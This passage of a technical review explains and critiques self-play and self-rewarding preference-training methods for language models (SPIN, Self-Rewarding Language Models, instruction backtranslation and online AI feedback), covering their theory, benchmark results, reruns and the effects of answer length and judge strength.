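*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which come from largely the same group, raise a different objection to the theory. Both argue that once the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the loss is constant, so any model minimises it, and both blame this for unstable training. The argument is right about a pair of identical answers, but it doesn't carry over to a model that only matches the data on average. Such a model still gives varied answers, and the calculation above shows that with the logistic loss any change to it raises the loss. The loss would be flat only if ℓ were linear. A milder version of the objection is more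 convincing. As the gap between the model and the data closes, the useful signal shrinks and chance differences within individual pairs matter more, especially with only one dataset answer per prompt.

Theorem 5.4 describes the ideal result of a round with the logistic loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The proof first finds the best possible scorer, f = log(p_data/π_t), which gives an answer a positive score if it appears more often in the dataset than in the model's output. Substituting f into π_t · exp(f/λ) gives the formula. The theorem assumes that a language model can represent the result and that training reaches the exact minimum.

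Suppose there are only two possible answers. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the data has 0.4 and 0.6, so the ratios of data to model are 0.5 and 3. With λ = 1, multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the model matches the data after one round. With λ = 2, the ratios are replaced by their square roots, and after rescaling the probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.38, which is part of the way to the data. With λ = 0.5, the ratios are squared, and after rescaling the model overshoots to 0.1 and 0.9.

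Each ideal round multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) by 1 − 1/λ.

| λ | Error multiplied by | First answer after round 1 | First answer after round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.00000007 | almost 1 |

The first answer's target is 0.40. When λ is above 1, the model approaches this target steadily. When λ is 0.5, the model jumps back and forth forever, and when λ is lower, each round ends further from the target than the last. With a large enough λ, the changes die out because SPIN's score, log(p_data/π_t), shrinks to zero as the model approaches the data. Iterative DPO with a moving reference and a fixed reward has no such target.

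The experiments set λ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last. (The appendix and code call this setting β, but NVIDIA's own implementation lists it as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the role of λ.) Taken literally, the theorem predicts that the first round would have made the first answer in the example almost impossible. Nothing that extreme happened, presumably because two passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.0000005 don't get close to the exact minimum. Later rounds also mixed in answers from the previous round, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem does little to explain why SPIN stayed stable, which was probably because training was short and made small updates.

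### From 58.14 to 63.16

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations. They sampled 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k and ran four rounds, which they number 0 to 3. The first round used 50,000 pairs, and each later round used 100,000, half of them from the round before. By their timings, the whole process takes about 36 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, most of it for training rather than generating answers.

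They tested the models on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The last column gives the scores of a model that others trained from the same starting point with ordinary DPO, on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4.

| Test | SFT model | SPIN round 1 | SPIN round 2 | SPIN round 4 | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (science) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.87 | 63.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.90 | 55.19 |
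| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.72 | 72.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.97 | 33.43 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.54 | 84.44 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.99 | 58.52 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 63.16 | 61.31 |

Five points is a large gain from data the model had already seen, but it is uneven. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of it, while Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. The TruthfulQA gain may come partly from the style of the dataset's answers, since a model that learns to admit ignorance, as in the Southampton example, should repeat fewer falsehoods. This is a guess that the paper doesn't test.

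Over three rounds, the model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and then 6.78. SPIN also slightly improved scores on three of four further reasoning and knowledge tests, but the sports reasoning score fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

The gains in the leaderboard average shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and finally 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached its limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth from the third round on and raised β fifty-fold in the last round. Both changes were meant to limit how much the model changed, so the small final gain doesn't show that it could not have improved further.

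SPIN was slightly behind DPO after one round and ahead on average after two, when it led on four of the six tests. The results support the claim that SPIN gained as much from old data on these tests as DPO did from new preference labels, but not that SPIN is better in general. SPIN ran for several rounds and DPO only once, so iterative DPO would have been a fairer comparison. The leaderboard also consists of tests with fixed answers, while people use preference training mainly to improve open-ended answers, and the MT-Bench table has no score for the DPO model.

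The two kinds of data were complementary. Running DPO on the GPT-4-rated pairs after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average to 64.05 and TruthfulQA from 54.90 to 60.07, so the preference labels evidently contained information that the SFT dataset did not.

### More rounds or just more training?

Two checks by Chen and colleagues suggest that SPIN's gains don't come simply from longer training. They gave the SFT model another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, and its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23. They also extended SPIN's first round with more passes over the same pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and the extra passes never matched the results of the second round.

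That is decent evidence for rounds, though not specifically for new answers, because the second round also had twice as many pairs as the first and an updated reference model. The *SPACE* experiments removed the first of these differences by using the same number of pairs in every round. SPACE is a variant of SPIN that scores the dataset's answer and the model's answer separately. Extra passes over the first round's pairs still did worse than a second round with new answers. But the reference model was updated there too, so neither experiment separates the effect of that update from the effect of the new answers.

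Chen and colleagues also compared 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 prompts in the first round, and the average score rose with each increase.

### Reruns and corrections

The original numbers are harder to reproduce than they should be. On 4 April 2024 Chen and colleagues announced that they had uploaded incorrect datasets, and replaced them. Hugging Face had also updated the starting model since their experiments, so anyone using their generated answers has to load the older version. In March 2024 a user reported a large drop on GSM8K with the newer version, according to the title of an entry in the *Issues* list of uclaml's repository.

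*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* both include new runs of SPIN with 50,000 UltraChat prompts. Each paper proposes a replacement for SPIN, so neither group had much reason to get the best results from it. Each paper also uses a different set of ten tests, and neither set matches the 2024 leaderboard's, so the averages below are comparable only within a row.

| Rerun | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
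| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SPACE*, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *Triplets*, zephyr-7b-sft-full | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

SPIN improved scores in both runs, but by less than in the original paper. The scores fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and peaked in the third round in both runs. *SPACE* cites two earlier papers that also found SPIN unstable.

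The *Triplets* run reproduces one of the main gains. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 35.54 over five rounds, close to the rise Chen and colleagues reported. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 2.76 to 22.88. Scores on the other eight tests fell by about one point on average. TruthfulQA, the other test with a large gain in 2024, was not among the ten.

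The same paper casts doubt on the claim that more ordinary fine-tuning would not have helped. Two passes of SFT on the same 50,000 conversations brought the average to 40.65, about level with SPIN after five rounds. SFT on all 200,000 reached 42.01, above SPIN's best. On GSM8K alone, this extra SFT raised the score from 25.85 to 42.25, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen a slight fall. Different training settings or different versions of the starting model could explain the conflict, but neither paper establishes the cause. SPIN's advantage over fine-tuning for longer therefore remains uncertain.

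In theory, SPIN brings the model closer to the dataset, but measurements taken during training complicate this. In the *SPACE* run, the margin between the two answers grew as intended, but only because the dataset's answers lost probability more slowly than the model's own. The same can happen in DPO, but it is a bigger problem for SPIN, given its aim. The average log-ratio of the dataset's answers is the change in their average log-probability, so when it falls below zero, the model has moved away from the data by the measure that SFT uses. The higher benchmark scores therefore can't simply come from a closer match to the dataset, and suppressing the model's characteristic mistakes may matter more.

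Wang and colleagues also complain that in nearly half of their training samples, the answer with the higher reward is the one the model is less likely to write. This is less worrying, because a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own answers than to someone else's, and the reward measures only how much that probability has changed since the last round.

Both replacements for SPIN outscored it in their inventors' tests. SPACE reached 52.43 after five rounds on Mistral-7B. The method in *Triplets* drops the reference model and adds a third answer, written by the original SFT model, which should rank below the current model's answer. It scored 43.47 on the Zephyr model and 41.79 without the third answer, so part of its lead over SPIN probably comes from dropping the reference model.

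### Whose answers the model imitated

The chosen answers in SPIN's training data came from OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues themselves report that UltraChat200k is a selection from about 1.4 million conversations that its developers produced with "OpenAI's Turbo APIs". This contradicts their description of the answers as human throughout the paper, and their claim that SPIN improves a model without feedback from stronger ones. It also explains why so many of the answers read like a chatbot's. For example, the answer to a question about the town of Horsham includes "I do not have access to the latest economic data", which a person would not normally write.

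SPIN's claim to need no *additional* labels holds, because it used no outside model during training and its starting model had already seen the same data. But that data contained answers from a stronger OpenAI model. In these experiments, SPIN learned more from those answers by contrasting them with the weaker model's own attempts. This also affects the comparison with DPO, since both methods relied on OpenAI's models, SPIN for answers and DPO for ratings. Human-written answers might work just as well, but the paper doesn't test that.

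Imitation can also teach a model to repeat a disclaimer without being cautious. After three rounds, the model began its answer to the Horsham question with the usual disclaimer about lacking recent data, then attributed a growth forecast of 2.3% a year to a 2019 report.

Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed dataset limits the method. If SPIN works perfectly, the model ends up writing answers like those in the dataset, and no better. Even before that point, when the model happens to write a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN still marks it as rejected and trains against it. Such mistakes should be rare while the model is weak and become more common as it catches up, and SPIN has no judge to find them.

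## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model scores its own answers

SPIN marks all of the model's own answers as rejected, including the good ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University instead had the model score its own answers to separate the good from the bad. They published the method in January 2024, the same month as SPIN. They took the iterative DPO loop that Xu and colleagues had described in December 2023 and replaced its separate reward model with the model being trained.

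Yuan and colleagues wanted to get past the limits of a fixed reward model. If one model both writes answers and scores them, learning to answer better might also make it a better judge, and each round would then start with better labels than the last.

### Seed data for two skills

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and two small datasets. Both datasets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked several answers to each prompt.

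The answering set has 3,200 English prompts, each with its top-ranked answer. The judging set has 1,630 examples, each with a prompt, an answer and scoring instructions. The model has to write a short justification, then a score out of five.

Open Assistant has rankings but no written justifications, so Yuan and colleagues had a model write justifications to train the judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the answering set alone, asked it to evaluate the ranked answers, and kept the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Because the model gave so many answers a 4, they also dropped some of the examples with that score. Self-rewarding still needs human work at the start, but far less than Llama 2's chat models did.

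Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Adding the judging set did not make its answers worse. M1 won 30.5% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned only on the answering set, lost 30.9%, and tied the rest.

The scoring instructions use an additive rubric, in which the judge adds a point for each of these:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
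3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It is tailored to the question, has nothing extraneous and reflects expert knowledge.

No point depends explicitly on whether the answer is correct. "Expert knowledge" comes closest, but a fluent wrong answer could plausibly score four.

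The wording of the rubric greatly affected how well the model's judgments matched human rankings. Yuan and colleagues first tried a rubric from an earlier Meta project, which also had a five-point scale but described each score as a separate option. With that rubric, the model trained only on answers agreed with the human order on 26.6% of pairs, and its scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings (−0.18). With the additive rubric, the same model agreed on 65.1% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues think the additive rubric helps because it breaks one hard judgment into several easier ones.

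### One prompt through the loop

Each round starts with new prompts, which a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes by imitating eight examples. A filter removes near-duplicates. The latest self-rewarding model then writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer three times. The scores vary because the model samples a new justification each time, so the method averages them.

Suppose the prompt asks how to keep a bicycle chain from rusting, and the model gives these invented scores:

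| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: clean, dry and oil the chain, with a schedule | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| B: oil the chain regularly | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | Discarded |
| C: clean and oil the chain, with a long introduction | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | Discarded |
| D: a history of bicycle chains, with one line on oil | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | Rejected |

Answers A and D become a preference pair. If all four averages were equal, the developer would drop the prompt. Averaging makes this less likely and separates A from C, whose first scores tied. Ties are a problem with whole-number scores. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a model judge marked answers out of ten, and 43% of pairs tied.

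DPO then trains the model to favour A over D. It uses only the order of the scores, so a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00 would count as much as this one, with 4.33 and 2.67.

Yuan and colleagues ran this loop twice. DPO on 3,964 pairs produced by M1 turned it into M2, and DPO on 6,942 pairs produced by M2 turned it into M3. Each round continued from the latest weights, whereas Xu and colleagues had gone back to the SFT model. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the supervised training that made M1, so only two involve self-rewarding.

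The loop also used an outside model, Llama 2-Chat, to write the prompts, and that model had been trained on a large number of human preferences. Using Llama 2-Chat was probably just a convenience, since M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts in a small test, although M2 and M3 tended to start answering them as well.

Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, chose which checkpoint of each model to keep. Every 200 training steps, it compared the newest checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. With 16 pairs per step, a full pass over the data takes only about 250 steps in the first DPO round and 430 in the second, so Claude 2 had few checkpoints to choose from. Still, an outside model determined when to stop, and any bias it had toward long answers could have affected the result.

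### Better marks, but not on every test

The table compares the three models with the one that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned only on the answering set. GPT-4 grades AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and the next four tests have fixed answers. The last row shows the share of pairs on which the model's scores agree with the human ranking.

| Measure | Answering set only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
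| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, coding and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
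| Judging accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled over the two rounds, and M3 scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). It also scored higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%), which is a more informative comparison because Meta built that model from the same pretrained model with far more human data.

GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts, and a win counted only if it preferred the same answer whichever of the two came first. Each new model beat the previous one by a margin far too large to be noise. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

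Human annotators agreed, at least on a small sample of 50 prompts. For each prompt, three annotators compared an answer from each of M1, M2 and M3 with one from the model trained only on answers, and the majority vote decided which was better. The advantage over that model grew from M1 to M3. The annotators did not know which model had written which answer, but they were the paper's own authors, so an independent group would have been more convincing.

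Mathematics and reasoning improved much less. When Yuan and colleagues divided the AlpacaEval prompts by topic, they found gains on most topics but not on mathematics and logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, the mathematics score rose from 3.05 to 3.50 and the reasoning score from 4.35 to 4.80, but the model trained only on answers had scored 5.30 in reasoning. Each of these categories has only ten questions, so small changes mean little. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also suspect that Open Assistant has too few reasoning prompts.

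On the tests with fixed answers, most scores slipped from M1 to M3. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, and point out that several of these tests are scored by which option the model gives the highest probability, rather than by an answer it writes. That explanation applies to ARC-Challenge but not to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model writes an answer. *CREAM* (2024) reports a similar pattern with a Llama-3 model that was prompted to score its own answers. Over two rounds, its scores fell on four of five tests but rose slightly on GSM8K.

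SPIN, in contrast, had raised its model's GSM8K score by 12 points. The models and starting points were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense. SPIN's chosen answers came from a stronger OpenAI model, while a self-rewarding model learns only from its own answers. If it cannot solve a problem, it will often fail to identify the correct solution when judging.

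### How much of the gain was length?

The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. This growth is the most serious problem with the headline result, because Yuan and colleagues report only the raw win rate, which favours long answers.

The new answers also look too long for the questions. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how long a response each AlpacaEval instruction needed, and it estimated three sentences or fewer for 63% of them. M3's answers averaged more than 400 words. Win rates rose for instructions of every expected length, but this doesn't remove the bias toward long answers, because M3 could have written too much in every group. The human check has the same problem, since people may also have preferred the longer answers.

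Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have played a part and call their results preliminary. A later rerun suggests that it can account for a lot. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct, with three rounds of DPO after the supervised stage:

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
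| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The model's raw win rate rose every round, but its length-controlled win rate rose about three points in the first round and then lost most of that gain. With a weaker starting model, the length-controlled rate rose from 10.65% to 12.58% and then fell to 10.74%. Zhou and colleagues were proposing a replacement for the method, and their models had a tenth as many parameters, so Llama 2 70B may well have done better. Even so, the 20.44% can't be treated as a measure of answer quality without correcting for length.

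### Did the improving judge help?

The model's answers and its judging both improved. That doesn't establish the paper's most distinctive claim, that the better judging caused some of the improvement in the answers.

Most of the improvement in judging came before self-rewarding began. Training on the 1,630 judging examples raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added three points. The test set was also small, with 541 examples and an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. If each example is one scored answer, that makes roughly 500 pairs, and three points would be about 15 of them. Two rank correlations also rose in both rounds, so self-rewarding probably improved judging modestly.

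The model's improvement as a judge is a little surprising, because the DPO rounds contained hardly anything that looked like a judging task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, treats the lack of direct training for the judge as a major limitation.

Even this small improvement could affect the answers only once. M1 judged the pairs for the first DPO round, exactly as a frozen judge would have. M2, whose accuracy was 1.7 points higher, judged the pairs for the second. The experiment stopped at M3, so its 81.7% accuracy had no effect on training.

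A direct test would run the second round twice on the same answers from M2, once with M2's scores and once with M1's. The paper and its appendices don't include this comparison or any other with a frozen judge. The closest experiment left out the judging examples at the start. The resulting models improved, but far less than M2 and M3. This shows that teaching a model to judge helps, but not that it helps for the judge to keep improving. The untrained judge often ignored the required format or gave everything a 4, so it produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs in the two rounds, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 with the trained judge. The difference in improvement may therefore come from the amount of data as much as from the quality of the labels.

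Stranges and Yang compared frozen and changing judges in 2026, though with a somewhat different method. Their judge describes what an answer is missing, and the rating measures how similar that description is to the answer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and compared it with the original model on 1,000 prompts. The trained model won 52.0% of the time when trained with a frozen copy as the judge, 51.3% when the judge changed along with the model, and 49.9% when trained on random labels. None of the differences were statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't support either kind of judge over the other. Stranges and Yang suggest that one reason to prefer a frozen judge is that a changing one also changes the target during training.

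Yuan and colleagues originally wrote in the abstract that frozen reward models cannot learn to improve during training. In the version for a July 2024 conference, they wrote instead that reward models need more human preference data to improve. This is more accurate, since RLHF teams were already retraining their reward models on new comparisons.

### From rating web pages to rating answers

The rubric that worked so badly came from the method's nearest predecessor, instruction backtranslation. Li, Yu and colleagues, also at Meta, published that method in August 2023 in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They started from the observation that the web already contains many good answers, but without the questions. For example, a passage about removing rust could answer "How do I get rust off a bicycle chain?"

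The method works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on 3,200 Open Assistant examples in reverse, so that it learns to guess the instruction from the answer.
2. Use it to write an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages from the web.
3. Have another model, fine-tuned on the same examples in the normal direction, rate each instruction and passage out of five.
4. Fine-tune on the best-rated examples together with the original 3,200, then use the improved model to rate all the candidates again.

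After two rounds, about 42,000 examples remained in the top group. The 65-billion-parameter model trained this way beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 71.8% for a model trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples. Filtering by the model's ratings was essential. In tests on a smaller model, unfiltered web examples did not help, however many were added.

To check whether the ratings improved, Li and colleagues also had an expert label 250 examples as good or bad. The second-round model picked out the good ones more accurately than the first-round model. The idea that a model could improve its own training data, and then do it better the next time, was therefore published five months before Self-Rewarding.

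The table sets out what Self-Rewarding took from this method and from iterative DPO.

| | Instruction backtranslation | Iterative DPO | Self-Rewarding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the answers | People, on the web | The model | The model |
| Who scores them | The model | A fixed reward model | The model |
| How the scorer learned to judge | No specific training | Separate training on human preferences | 1,630 examples, alongside training to answer |
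| What the next round trains on | The best examples | The best and worst answers | The best and worst answers |

Only the third row has something new in the last column. Self-Rewarding trains one model both to answer and to judge, and Yuan and colleagues say that, as far as they know, this combination was uncommon. They also describe instruction backtranslation as a self-rewarding model "in a specialized setting". They took their 3,200 seed examples and test prompts from the backtranslation recipe, and Xian Li and Jason Weston worked on both papers. Even if the combination was new, Self-Rewarding is clearly follow-on work from two earlier Meta projects.

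Yuan and colleagues also tried the older approach of fine-tuning only on the best examples, using 11,254 of the model's answers that had scored a perfect five. The resulting model did no better than the one trained only on the answering set, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%. A model can learn things from web passages that it would not have written itself. Its own best answers probably contain less that is new to it, so the contrast with its worst answers seems necessary.

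### A guarantee for a different kind of self-reward

Two years later, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offered what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the method. Their theory has no rubric and no written judgment. The reward is the log-probability that the current model π_t gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$$

An answer gets a high reward if the model was likely to write it. Putting this reward into DPO's ideal result, with the current model as the reference, gives

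$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y|x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y|x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

so each round raises the model's probabilities to a power and rescales them. Suppose there are two possible answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 1. Squaring and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31 after one round, 0.84 and 0.16 after two, and 0.96 and 0.04 after three. The model becomes surer of whichever answer it already favoured. If that was the wrong one, it becomes surely wrong.

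The theorems are about this growing confidence. Fu and colleagues write y\* for the model's most likely answer to a prompt and define a "policy condition number":

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y^*|x)}\right]$$

κ is 2 if the model's most likely answer always has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if that probability is always 0.01. A high κ therefore means that the model gives even its most likely answer a low probability.

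A model "fails" on a prompt if its most likely answer has a probability of one half or less. Theorem 4.1 shows that, in the worst case, the failure rate after one round of training is at least of the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where κ₀ describes the starting model, n is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of models training could choose from. So if the starting model gives its most likely answers low probabilities, one round with few examples can't reliably raise them above one half.

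Theorem 5.3 covers T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance that the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. Fu and colleagues think this explains why self-rewarding works, because the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and after that its weak start no longer matters.

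The exponential decay can at most halve the bound. It shrinks only the second term, which can't be larger than the first because c is the lowest confidence over all rounds, including the start, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. For example, take a starting model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, and whose confidence never falls below that in later rounds. With n = 10,000, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.40 after one round, 0.26 after two and 0.22 after three, and it never falls below 0.20.

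The definition of failure also suits some tasks better than others. For a mathematics problem with a short answer, it makes sense to want most of the probability on one response. But an open question has many good answers, and a good model spreads its probability over them. To give one particular 200-token answer a probability above one half, a model would have to give each token a probability of about 99.7% on average, so practically every chatbot fails on practically every open question under this definition.

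The theory's reward, an answer's log-probability under the model, also differs from the scoring that Yuan and colleagues used. A rubric judge is useful only because it can give five points to an answer that the model was unlikely to write. The two rewards treat length in opposite ways. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of about −22 and a 200-token answer about −45. A model that maximised this reward would tend towards short answers, whereas the self-rewarding Llama's answers more than doubled in length.

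Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how far the two kinds of reward diverge. They compared the rubric scores of a self-rewarding Mistral-7B with its DPO reward, the log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for an answer. The two rewards favored different answers in about half of all pairs, as would be expected if they were unrelated. The log-ratio isn't the same as the log-probability in the theory, but the comparison shows that the scores a model gives its answers can be very different from what its probabilities imply.

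Fu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the log-probability a "stylized" reward, say that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and note that their guarantees don't extend to full Transformers, the type of network behind Llama 2. In support of their theory, they cite later methods that use a model's confidence as the reward on reasoning problems, and the theory fits those methods better.

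Fu and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They say that the exponential decay agrees with published results, including those of Yuan and colleagues, in which performance rises quickly and then levels off. But in Yuan and colleagues' Self-Rewarding paper, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first DPO round and 5.1 in the second, with no sign yet of levelling off.

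## The model's own answers judged by another model

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and judges them. In the first half of 2024, several other groups also compared a model's own answers with each other, but used a different model to choose the better one. That judge can be much stronger than the model being trained. The drawback is that the method again depends on an outside source of labels.

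### A fresh verdict at every step

Iterative DPO samples and labels a large batch of answers before each round. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, shortened the round to a single training step. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they published the method in February 2024. Each step has three parts:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch of 128.
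2. A judge model reads each pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts decides the winner.
3. The current model makes one update on these pairs.

Xu and colleagues had needed a trained reward model to label answers, whereas here a prompted model does it directly. The update can use any loss that takes a preference pair, and Guo and colleagues tried three. Write h for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The losses are then

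$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\ 1 - \beta h)$$

DPO's loss always falls a little as the gap, h, widens. The SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) loss stops falling once h reaches 1/β. IPO penalises the model for overshooting a target value of h, so h should end up near 0.5 at the β of 1 used here.

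The model in training was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the largest. Human raters compared the resulting answers with those from offline versions of the same methods, which trained on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
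| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

When raters compared summaries from online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF side by side, they preferred online DPO's 58% of the time. They judged 26% of the comparisons to be ties and chose no other method more than 7% of the time. Online DPO's answers were longer, which raters tend to like, but they also scored higher than the other methods' answers of similar length.

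These differences are large, but online training changed two things at once. It used fresh answers and replaced the human labels with those of a much larger model. A test with smaller judges helps separate their effects. The table shows how often online DPO's summaries won when Gemini Pro, another Google model, graded them.

| Judge during training | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
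| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was no bigger than the model being trained, online DPO clearly beat the SFT model but lost to offline DPO. So fresh answers alone were not enough to beat human labels on this task, and much of online DPO's advantage came from the strong judge. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving online DPO with the smallest judge 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46.

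A judge can still help a model larger than itself. On the helpfulness task, PaLM 2-S trained with PaLM 2-XS as its judge beat its SFT version 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it beat them 92% and 89% of the time. Guo and colleagues think a weak judge can be useful because choosing between two answers is easier than writing one.

They also tested whether using the judge directly worked better than training a reward model on its verdicts. Online DPO with the reward model from RLAIF beat RLAIF, but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the prompted judge. This fits the staleness problem Lee and colleagues had described, since a prompted judge doesn't need training on old answers.

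A developer can also change what the judge prefers by rewriting its prompt. Guo and colleagues trained three versions of a model on the helpfulness task. They prompted the judge to prefer helpful answers for the first version, "helpful and short" answers for the second, and "helpful and very short" answers for the third. Average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and then 40. The human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the shortest answers had lost nearly all the improvement from training.

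### When no single score fits

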